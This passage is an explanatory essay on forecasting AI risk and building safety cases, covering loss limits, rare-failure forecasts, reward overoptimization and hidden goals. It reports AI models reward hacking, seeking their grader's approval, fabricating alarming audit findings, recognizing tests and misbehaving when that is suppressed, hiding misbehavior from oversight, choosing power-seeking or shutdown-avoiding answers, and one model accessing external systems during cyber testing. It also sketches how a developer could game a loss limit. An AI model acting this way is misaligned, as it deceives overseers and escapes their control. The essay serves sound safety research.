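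Some dangerous abilities may hardly affect the loss. An ability that matters for few tokens barely changes the average loss, and OpenAI measures that average only on its own code. If two models predict that code equally well but one has trained on far more virology papers, that model could be much more helpful to someone making a biological weapon.

Larsen and colleagues consider a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no model to a lower loss than today's models have for at least the next few months. They don't think developers need to know the loss at which each ability appears. If lower loss generally means more ability, staying at today's level avoids the next abilities without anyone having to predict them. They think the case for slowing down is already strong enough because safety methods and security are inadequate.

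This argument supports a pause but doesn't help developers choose the limits that come after it. Pachocki's plan would allow lower loss as monitoring improves, so developers would eventually have to decide how large a reduction is safe. At the 2026 rate, even a reduction of 0.02 amounts to about seven weeks of progress. Without a theory connecting loss to particular abilities, developers could find out how a reduction changes a model's abilities only by training the model and testing it.

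### What happens once loss is a limit

All the data relating loss to ability come from a period when developers wanted loss to be as low as possible. Under a limit, they would want the most capable model whose measured loss was still high enough to comply. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) considers a similar problem for limits on computing power and argues that a definition has to keep working even if companies adjust or relabel what they do to get around it.

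The crudest way around a limit on loss is to train a model never to output the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to every token containing a Z, and because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, its loss would be infinite. Larsen and colleagues give this example and admit that anyone would notice. A milder version would look less strange. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.69, and a developer trains it to assign a probability of one in a million to a token that makes up 1 percent of the test. Its loss on that token rises to 13.8, which raises the average to about 0.82. Measured by loss, the model has gone from the range where Pachocki expects transformative abilities to a level that OpenAI passed in 2026, although the only change is that it almost never outputs one token.

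In Woodward's terms, this is like nailing a barometer's dial in place, which changes the reading but not the weather. Auditors could look for such tricks by inspecting the training data and code, or by briefly training the model further to bring back what the developer had suppressed. But some cases would be hard to judge, because a company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once or to divide text into tokens differently, and either change could raise the measured loss.

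A limit could weaken the connection between loss and ability even if every company complied. Companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more people and computing power into RL. Ivanov's figure of 6.9 points a year comes from a period when companies could work on both, so progress at fixed loss might be faster under a limit. It might instead be slower if further gains from RL depend on better base models. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's base models are good enough for RL to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could find other ways to improve AI despite the limit.

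Companies could also keep looking for better pretraining methods without using them. Suppose better methods alone account for the recent fall in loss of 0.156 a year, and a developer stays at 0.80 for a year while its research continues. When the limit ends, its next model could have a loss of about 0.64, skipping the range from 0.68 to 0.70. The unused methods could also leak to a company that had never agreed to the limit. Larsen and colleagues would therefore like to restrict research on pretraining methods too, but they support a limit on loss even without that restriction. They think the limit would be harmful only if the damage from catching up quickly later outweighed the benefit of the extra time.

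Kaplan's alternative is to track several measures together. According to oaoage, these include general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds how much of the research AI does by itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Several of these are closer than loss to what people fear about AI, and a trick that distorts one measure may not distort the others. But companies could game these measures too. For example, a company could have employees approve more of the AI's decisions and then report that AI does less of the research by itself, even if the employees approved nearly everything.

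## Forecasting rare failures

Pretraining loss reveals little about rare misbehavior, so developers test for it directly by giving the model queries and counting the bad responses. These tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. If a model fails on one query in a million, a test with 1,000 queries has a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the failure, but a billion queries will produce about 1,000 failures. A model that answers 3,000 random queries without failing could still have a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which is a million failures per billion queries.

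### Extending the tail

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from a test in which nothing went wrong. A response is either bad or not, but the chance that a query draws out a bad response can be anything from zero to 1. They call this the query's elicitation probability. Two queries might both get a harmless answer even though one has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in a billion. The method has four steps:

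1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query. This can mean sampling many responses or, for one specific bad response, calculating the probability the model gives it.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment.

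In terms of probabilities, the line is a power law:

−log Q(n) = A/n^k

About one query in n has an elicitation probability of at least Q(n), so Q(n) is roughly the highest elicitation probability to expect among n queries. The constants A and k come from the fitted line. OpenAI's formula for GPT-4's coding scores has the same form, with compute in place of the number of queries.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1 percent have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.01 percent, and the very worst query has 0.1 percent. The negative logarithm falls from 9.21 to 6.91, so it shrinks by a quarter with each tenfold increase in n. Extending this gives:

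| Number of queries | −log Q | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (from the test) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (from the test) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2% |
| 1 million | 2.91 | 5% |
| 1 billion | 1.23 | 29% |

Some theory supports the straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three distributions, whatever distribution the values themselves come from. Engineers use this result to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, which gives a straight line on this plot. They give arguments for that choice but suggest that forecasters could check the other two each time.

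A model can also be risky when no single query is especially likely to produce a bad response. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one bad response is 63 percent. The method also forecasts this combined risk and the share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for dangerous information about each of 19 chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these requests to make forecasts, then compared the forecasts with the results on much larger sets. In another experiment, they wrote 100,000 system prompts, instructions that give a model a role such as health assistant. They asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself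 elsewhere.

The table shows the average error as a factor, so 10 means a forecast was typically ten times too high or too low. For comparison, it includes a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the test queries rather than only the worst ones.

| What they forecast | Tail method | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst request's elicitation probability | 50 | 250 |
| Share of requests above a threshold, from 1,000 test requests | 6 | 11,000 |
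| Chance of at least one bad response, from 1,000 test requests | 20 | 320 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 | 13,000 |

The average error was a factor of 50, but 72 percent of the forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of 10. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method therefore usually works but occasionally fails badly, and a developer can't tell which has happened. It doesn't tend to underestimate the worst request, though. It did so 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal curve.

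Most of these results concern the probability of one specific harmful response, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained useful instructions. Their forecasts of the worst request's elicitation probability were off by an average of 17 percentage points. They also used forecasts to choose which of two models should write test queries on a fixed budget. Their choices were correct 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always making the same choice.

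### What the test can't contain

None of these forecasts went beyond a thousand times the size of the test. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million, and checking that forecast would require generating a billion queries. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue but haven't shown that it does.

The forecasts also assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. People who want harmful answers change their requests when a model refuses, and users find new uses for new models. In Woodward's terms, the formula predicts the effect of intervening on the number of queries, but not on who sends them or why. Developers could reduce the mismatch by testing on queries from a small public trial, or by updating the forecast with real queries after release.

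Even when test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, the worst test queries may have nothing in common with the worst deployment queries. Suppose one query in 10 million describes a situation in which the model misbehaves 90 percent of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including such a query, so the ten highest scores would almost certainly not reflect the problem. A billion deployment queries would include about 100 of them. This significantly limits how much a safety case can rely on such a forecast.

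Developers can instead search for bad behavior directly, by adjusting queries or further training the model until the behavior appears. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find behavior too rare to ever occur in use, and can miss behavior if developers try the wrong kinds of query.

### Why repeated attempts follow a power law

In 2024, two groups of researchers found a similar power law for repeated attempts at the same task. One group had models try mathematics problems many times, and the other repeatedly tried to get harmful answers from models. In both cases, with k attempts per problem and success on any attempt counting, the results followed

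−log(average success rate) = a/k^b

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a power law is puzzling here. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1−p)^k, which falls exponentially with k and so much faster than a power law. With a p of 0.5, the chance of failure is 0.2 percent after 9 attempts and about 1 in 10^30 after 99. When the researchers plotted individual problems, the failure rate on each one did fall exponentially.

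The power law comes from averaging over problems of different difficulty. For example, suppose p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance of failing all k attempts, (1−p)^k, then averages exactly 1/(k+1), so the failure rate is 10 percent after 9 attempts, 1 percent after 99 and 0.1 percent after 999. After k attempts, the model has solved nearly all the problems with p well above 1/k. The remaining failures are mostly problems with p below about 1/k, which make up about 1/k of all problems.

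The general case takes only a few lines. Suppose that near p = 0, the density of problems is C·p^(b−1). For small p, (1−p)^k is close to e^(−pk), so

average failure rate ≈ ∫ C·p^(b−1)·e^(−pk) dp

Substituting u = pk gives

average failure rate ≈ (C/k^b)·∫ u^(b−1)·e^(−u) du

The remaining integral doesn't depend on k, so the failure rate is proportional to 1/k^b. When failures are rare, −log(average success rate) is almost equal to the average failure rate, so it follows the same power law. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law only if the density of very hard problems has this form.

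This explains one regularity with another and also implies when the power law will fail. Llama 3 8B Instruct was a known exception, because its rate of harmful answers rose faster than any power law allows. The measured values of p explain why. Every harmful request succeeded within the number of attempts allowed, so the model had no tail of requests with extremely small p. Although the researchers already knew about the exception and so did not forecast it, they measured the distribution of p separately and did not adjust it to fit.

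The law must also eventually stop holding on any fixed set of problems. If the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving the hardest problem on each attempt, the average failure rate will fall exponentially after several tens of thousands of attempts. If the model can never solve some of the problems, the average will instead level off. You can't predict either change from a curve fitted to the first thousand attempts.

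Knowing where the power law comes from also makes it easier to forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the distribution of p and calculated the exponent from it, instead of extending the curve. On artificial data with a known exponent, this reduced the relative error by about a factor of ten. They can't explain why so many problems have p near zero. The answer depends on what makes problems hard for a model, and finding it would probably require looking at how the model solves them.

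### Pushing a reward too far

These forecasts take a finished model as given, but training can make a misbehavior more or less common. In RL, it can become more common when the reward doesn't quite measure what the developers want. The reward may come from a reward model, a network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human ratings are expensive, they used one large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimized harder for a small model's score, that score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

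They fitted two formulas for the large model's score, R:

- choosing the best of n answers: R = d·(α − β·d)
- RL: R = d·(α − β·log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the answers have moved from the original model's. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and larger reward models withstood more optimization. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, choosing the best of n answers gives the highest quality at d = 2, where n is about 150. Quality returns to its starting level at d = 4, where n is about 24 million. Gao and colleagues proposed the first formula using data for n up to about 1,000, and it also predicted the results well for n up to 60,000.

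Random error in a reward model's scores can explain part of this pattern. Suppose each score is an answer's quality plus a random error, and both follow bell curves of equal width. The highest-scoring answer then usually has a positive error. If it scores 4 points above average, its expected quality is only 2 points above average. But under these assumptions, the chosen answer's expected quality never falls as the number of answers grows. The fall must have another cause, such as strange answers that the reward model greatly overrates.

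In 2024, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues reported a similar decline in methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Thomas Coste and colleagues had reduced the problem in 2023 by combining several reward models and giving more weight to the lower scores. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Rosu and Wang trained a model to investigate other models for hidden misbehavior. When they rewarded it for each investigation separately, it learned to make up alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. Having a judge compare two investigations worked better, but they also had to have the model investigate some models with nothing to find. Gao's formula could perhaps have described the decline in quality here, but it couldn't have predicted that the decline would take the form of false alarms.

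Penalizing a model for cheating can teach it to cheat in ways a monitor misses, as Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. They instead confined what the model learned from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they deleted after training. In small models with simple monitors, this method could also prevent cheating that the monitors hadn't detected.

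### How traits spread during RL

A trait can spread even if the reward never mentions it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that George Price published in 1970 for evolution. Let s be how much of a trait an output shows, and w the factor by which a training update multiplies that output's probability. The change in the trait's average level is

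ΔT = Cov(w, s)

which is the covariance between the two. A second term is needed if the score of a given output can itself change, as it can for traits measured inside the network. Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers agree with the user's guess. An update makes those answers 1.2 times as probable, because they were more often correct, and the others 0.95 times as probable. The share that agree rises to 24 percent, and the covariance is 0.04.

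To test this, Soubki and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompts included a hint about the answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the hints were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint on a separate set of questions. The equation closely matched the measured change.

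That match is weak evidence because the equation is true by definition. The equation also uses the probabilities from after the update, so it accounts for a change but doesn't forecast it. The experiment is better evidence, because the researchers changed the accuracy of the hints, kept the reward the same, and got different behavior. A developer could use the idea to forecast changes by checking, before training, which traits tend to accompany high rewards.

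*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper also predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that.

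An earlier forum post, *Physics of RL*, gives a simple model of why this might happen. Suppose a training run consists of a million attempts. With 10 kinds of task, a model gets 100,000 attempts to learn the tricks specific to each kind, but with 10,000 kinds it gets only 100. If reward-seeking, or working out what the grader rewards, is useful on every task, the model can practice it on all million attempts either way. In the post's simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied training had to be for it to take over, and the relation was close to a power law.

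The result assumes, perhaps wrongly, that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. A commenter on the post observed that arithmetic also transfers well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Task variety could therefore favor useful general skills as much as reward-seeking. The post describes its model as a source of hypotheses that still need experiments.

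Researchers have tested parts of this theory. Van der Weij and colleagues report verifying their decomposition in several RL setups and models. This supports their way of measuring the pressures, but it is not evidence for the prediction about variety. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether RL increases reward-seeking at all. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions chose what the grader favored more often.

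vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and found no such effect. The two results could both be right, since the models and their training differed in many ways. Neither experiment varied the range of tasks while holding compute fixed, so neither tests the prediction about variety. A direct test would train copies of one model for equally long, some on a few kinds of task and some on thousands, and then compare how often they side with the grader.

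## What each kind of account can support in a safety argument

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide whether its forecasts, test results and findings about the model's internals are good enough evidence that the model is safe. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains how developers could write one for advanced AI. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks. The UK AI Security Institute has drafted templates, including one for arguing that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks.

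### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "offering this model to customers for the next six months is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe". Clymer and colleagues want the developer to put a number on "very unlikely", such as a probability below 0.1 percent. The developer then divides the top claim into sub-claims about particular disasters, such as "the model won't copy itself off the company's servers", until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. The developer also states any assumptions about the setting, for example that nobody will steal the model's weights.

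Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument for the sub-claims:

- **Inability:** the model couldn't cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
- **Control:** the model couldn't cause the harm with the existing safeguards in place.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause the harm but won't, because it reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that have earned trust judge the model to be safe.

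They expected developers to move down this list as models became more capable. They also rated 16 example arguments for practicality, strength and how well the arguments would work for very powerful models. None got full marks on all three.

Scaling laws and benchmark trends matter most for arguing that a model is unable to cause harm, because they concern how capable it is. Mechanistic accounts matter most when the argument is that a model can be trusted, which depends on why it behaves well. Control arguments depend mostly on the safeguards, which can fail unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, notes that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons.

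### Staying below a dangerous level until the next test

The usual inability argument concerns a model that already exists. Experts work out how the model might cause a disaster and design proxy tasks, which are safer tasks that any model capable of causing the disaster should be able to do. The developer trains the model on those tasks and shows that it still fails.

Developers also need an argument about the models they will have before the next round of tests. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. Testing at that interval is reasonable only if models can't go from harmless to dangerous within a single fourfold increase.

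Suppose a developer's best model scores 150 on a capability index, scores have been rising by 15 points a year, and the next tests are six months away. Experts think that a particular attack would take a score of at least 160. The full argument might look like this:

| Premise | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The attack requires the abilities that the proxy tasks measure | Expert judgment |
| No model with a score below 160 can do the proxy tasks | A fitted relation between index scores and results on the tasks |
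| The current model scores 150, and testers have drawn out its full ability | Tests, including training on the tasks |
| The best score will rise by less than 10 points in six months | The trend in scores |
| The developer won't change its training in a way that breaks the trend | The developer's plans |
| Users won't get much more out of the model than testers did | Experience with earlier models |
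| Therefore, no model in use will be able to carry out the attack before the next tests | All of the above |

The trend gives a forecast of 157.5, which is 2.5 points below the limit. That margin is too small if progress can speed up as much as it did at Anthropic, where scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A speedup of 1.9 would take the score to 164 in six months, and one of 2.8 would take it to 171. To allow for a speedup of 2.8, the developer would have to test again after about 12 weeks or start from a score below 139.

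A safety margin also has to cover the worst errors, not just the average. Krajewski's benchmark formula missed by 2.0 points on average but by 5.6 on its worst benchmark. To show that a forecasting method fails less than once in 1,000 forecasts, a developer would need about 3,000 without a failure, and nobody has a record like that.

A safety argument can use a less reliable forecast if safeguards limit the harm when the forecast is wrong. If the forecast is too low one time in 20, and the safeguards prevent 98 percent of the disasters that would follow, the overall risk is 0.1 percent. But this calculation assumes that the safeguards work equally well whether or not the forecast is right. A new training method might make a model both more capable than forecast and better at evading the safeguards.

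The trend can't show that training methods will stay the same. Lorica attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to RL, and that gap is more than twice the margin in this example. Developers can also misjudge how long a trend will last when its causes are unclear, as with the break that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's loss curve.

A trend also can't show that testers have drawn out a model's full ability. Suppose testers always miss 10 points of ability. Every score is then 10 points too low, but the trend has the same slope and forecasts the next measured score just as well. The model that scored 150 would already have reached the dangerous level. Clymer and colleagues consider training on human demonstrations the best available check. If a model still can't do a task after that training, it probably can't do it in the way people demonstrated, though it might find another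 way.

The relation between index scores and proxy task results is also a regularity, and it can fail if a developer trains a model on unusual data. A model with an ordinary overall score could be much better at biology than other models with the same score. The developer should therefore run the proxy tasks whenever it can, and use the index only for models that don't exist yet.

### How the inability argument weakened in 2026

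Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of how employees used Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) considered the survey weak evidence because it was small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no. Beyond the survey, the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating all of it.

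METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of them. The conclusion was probably true, but Anthropic's published argument didn't establish it.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that the company's best task-based tests for this risk had saturated, meaning that models did so well that the tests could no longer measure improvement. A saturated test can't support an inability argument, because it doesn't show what the model is unable to do. METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

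Anthropic's policy also sets its threshold for AI-driven progress at twice the earlier pace. Cotra explains that the company can meet the threshold by expecting such progress as well as by observing it. In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

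The public data couldn't have settled the question, since the confidence interval for the speedup includes values on both sides of 2. But a company can reasonably act on a much less certain forecast when it is a warning than when it is part of a safety case. If a warning is wrong, the company takes some unnecessary precautions, whereas an error in a safety case may lead it to release a dangerous model.

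### Compute thresholds in law and company policy

Some laws rely on the simpler regularity that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers can contest this presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 operations.

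Lawmakers have good reasons to base thresholds on compute. Developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, and large computing clusters are hard to hide. The thresholds also don't have to establish that smaller models are safe, because their main purpose is to select models that need closer attention.

But a fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as training methods improve. In Patel and Han's experiments with small models, better data and methods together cut the compute needed for a given score about 44-fold between 2019 and 2025. If large models gained as much, a score that would have required 10^26 operations in 2019 would have required about 2 × 10^24 in 2025, below both legal thresholds.

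In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that this figure includes RL and calls it bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If such models need less compute than expected, someone might be able to train a dangerous one on a cluster too small to attract attention. A commenter points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10^26, since Kaplan's statement covers only most of its releases.

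Under California's law, a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations doesn't count as a frontier model, however capable it is. The law covers a developer that trains at least one larger model, but it would miss one that reached the same level of ability using only smaller training runs.

Developers' own policies mostly set thresholds by ability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Compute still matters in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* because the framework takes its scope from the California and EU laws. Thresholds based on ability don't go out of date as methods improve, but they depend on good tests and on developers reacting in time. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports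 that OpenAI tightened its controls and began rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model accessed external systems during cyber testing.

### No mechanism for hidden goals

As models become more capable, developers will have to argue that they can trust a model that could do serious harm. A trustworthiness argument needs to show that the model behaves well in reliable tests and will keep doing so in use. Clymer and colleagues point out that the second part can fail for the same reasons as a forecast of rare failures: people may use the model differently from the testers, or the tests may omit a rare input.

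The hardest case is a model that behaves well because it is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave. If it can recognize tests, running more of them doesn't help much. In principle, researchers could avoid this problem by looking inside the model for the hidden goal. To conclude that there isn't one, they would need all of these premises:

| Premise | Main difficulty in current language models |
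|---|---|
| Researchers know what a hidden goal would look like inside the model | It might be one direction in the model's activity, or a pattern spread over thousands of components |
| Their method covers every part of the model that could contain it | Circuit tracing, for example, doesn't explain attention |
| They have correctly identified what each part does | Researchers often mislabel features, even in arithmetic |
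| The parts they can't explain don't contain such a goal | The unexplained parts are still large |
| The result holds for inputs they didn't examine | An attribution graph covers one prompt |
| Further training won't create a hidden goal | No theory predicts which mechanisms training will add |

Finding a hidden goal would be much easier than ruling one out. Researchers need only identify the mechanism on one prompt and show experimentally that changing it changes the model's behavior. To show that no such mechanism exists, they have to account for the whole model, including parts that only become active in situations they haven't thought of.

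A search that finds no hidden goal is some evidence that a model doesn't have one. Suppose that 5 percent of models trained in a certain way have a hidden goal, and that a search method finds it in 90 percent of those models and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a hidden goal falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, which is still five times the 0.1 percent limit in the earlier example. The developer also has to know how often the method works. Researchers would probably measure this by training models to have hidden goals and then searching for them, but goals that arise by accident may be harder to find. If the method finds only half of these accidental goals, the chance falls only to 2.6 percent.

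Researchers can sometimes prove from a network's design that it can't contain a particular mechanism. For example, an ordinary one-layer transformer can't contain an induction head. Researchers can know this without inspecting the weights, and it remains true after more training. But large language models have enough layers and parameters for a huge range of mechanisms, and no known design limit would rule out hidden goals while leaving the models useful.

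### What a proof costs

Turning an understanding of the mechanism into a guarantee takes a lot of work, even in tiny networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP layer, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1, and copied the numbers that got the most attention.

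There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so the researchers could measure a network's accuracy exactly by running it on every one. They then used their understanding of the mechanism to prove a minimum accuracy with far less calculation:

| Method | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only simple inputs, and prove that the rest follow from them | 34 million | 95.3% |
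| Also use the account of how attention depends on a number's size | 2 million | 70.2% |

The simple inputs in the second method contain at most three different numbers. If one of these networks gets the relevant simple inputs right, it is guaranteed to get a more complicated one right too. The proof therefore takes about four million times less computation than running every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than 5 percentage points lower.

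The third method guarantees much less accuracy, even though the networks are the same and still get 99.9 percent of inputs right. The account of the mechanism leaves out many small, noise-like effects in the network, and a proof has to hold even if they combine in the most harmful way. For example, if 20 effects each push an answer up or down by 1 at random, they typically add up to about 4 or 5 in one direction, but a proof has to allow for 20. Without one of the mathematical tricks that Gross and colleagues used to limit this problem, the guarantee fell to 35 percent. Some other versions of the proof guaranteed practically nothing.

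This problem would probably be much worse in a language model, where errors can pass through dozens of layers and grow in each one. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice. Nobody could check every input either, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens.

These guarantees are also too weak to rule out rare disasters. A model guaranteed to handle at least 95.3 percent of queries correctly could still fail on 47 million out of every billion. A proof also needs an exact definition of success, which is easy to write for picking the largest number, but nobody has one for having no hidden goals.

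Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. This could make proofs practical for larger networks, but it seems poorly suited to ruling out hidden goals. Such an estimate would treat the unexplained parts of a network as random noise, and a hidden goal in those parts would not be random.

Proofs could still help us judge explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists them as one way to compare mechanistic explanations, because a more accurate explanation should allow a shorter proof with a tighter guarantee. It also cites later work on these proofs by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

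### What Anthropic's trustworthiness argument relies on

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable unreleased model. Its argument about misalignment, the problem of models acting against their developers' intentions, depends heavily on the first claim: "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities." Anthropic means that they probably can't deliberately get around its oversight without leaving evidence. If that is true, not having seen serious misalignment is good evidence that there isn't any, but otherwise it shows very little.

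The report gives four reasons to think the models don't have severe, undetected misalignment in most situations. One is an extrapolation from earlier Anthropic models, which were trained similarly and showed no such problem. Like a forecast of benchmark scores, this depends on the training staying similar. Another comes from experiments in which Anthropic deliberately trained models to be misaligned. These are closer to interventions in Woodward's sense, because the researchers changed the training and observed the effect on behavior. The other two concern how Anthropic trained these particular models and how they did on its alignment tests.

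Anthropic lists several weaknesses of the argument. Models might be better at hiding misbehavior or recognizing tests than the company believes, and their abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Any of these could make earlier models a poor guide to new ones.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.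 Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied on the models' limited ability, along with experience of previous models. The argument began as a case for trusting the models but turned out to depend largely on what they couldn't do. The conclusion is therefore temporary, because developers are trying to make the models more capable.

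Interpretability has contributed evidence about particular premises of safety arguments. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model's tests and risks, reports that the model misbehaved more often when researchers suppressed a direction associated with being tested. This suggested that the model's perfect score might depend on recognizing the tests, which researchers could hardly have learned from the score alone. The experiment was useful evidence against a premise of the safety argument, but it couldn't rule out other hidden tendencies.

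### Relying on trends or on mechanisms

The best argument for relying on regularities is that they already work well enough for some decisions. A developer has to decide whether to start a training run before there is any model to examine, and at that stage a forecast from smaller models may be the only quantitative evidence. Forecasts take few resources to make, and other people can check them against the result. By contrast, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. Larsen and colleagues think a limit on pretraining loss would be harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because loss is a specific number.

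This advantage disappears if companies keep the data to themselves, as Anthropic did with much of the evidence behind the speedup that METR estimated.

The best argument for requiring mechanisms is that safety matters most when conditions change, which is also when trends are least reliable. The past scores of a small network that had learned modular addition gave no reason to expect it to "ungrok". Varma and colleagues could predict this because their theory explained why the network used one circuit rather than another.

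No one has a theory like that for a large language model, so requiring a full mechanistic safety case today would amount to banning the release of these models. Some people may think a ban is justified, but they should argue for it directly. If developers do release models, a more realistic requirement is mechanistic evidence for the premises that trends can't support. For example, searching for signs that a model is deliberately doing badly on the proxy tasks would help show whether testers have measured its full ability. Developers could then use the trend to forecast how long the result will remain valid.

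Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors continue to check a safety case after release and withdraw approval if its premises fail. With a forecast, the developer can state in advance what would count as failure, such as a score more than 3 points above the trend. Setting such a condition for a mechanistic argument is much harder, because any further training could change the mechanisms, and nobody yet knows how much training should prompt researchers to examine the model again.
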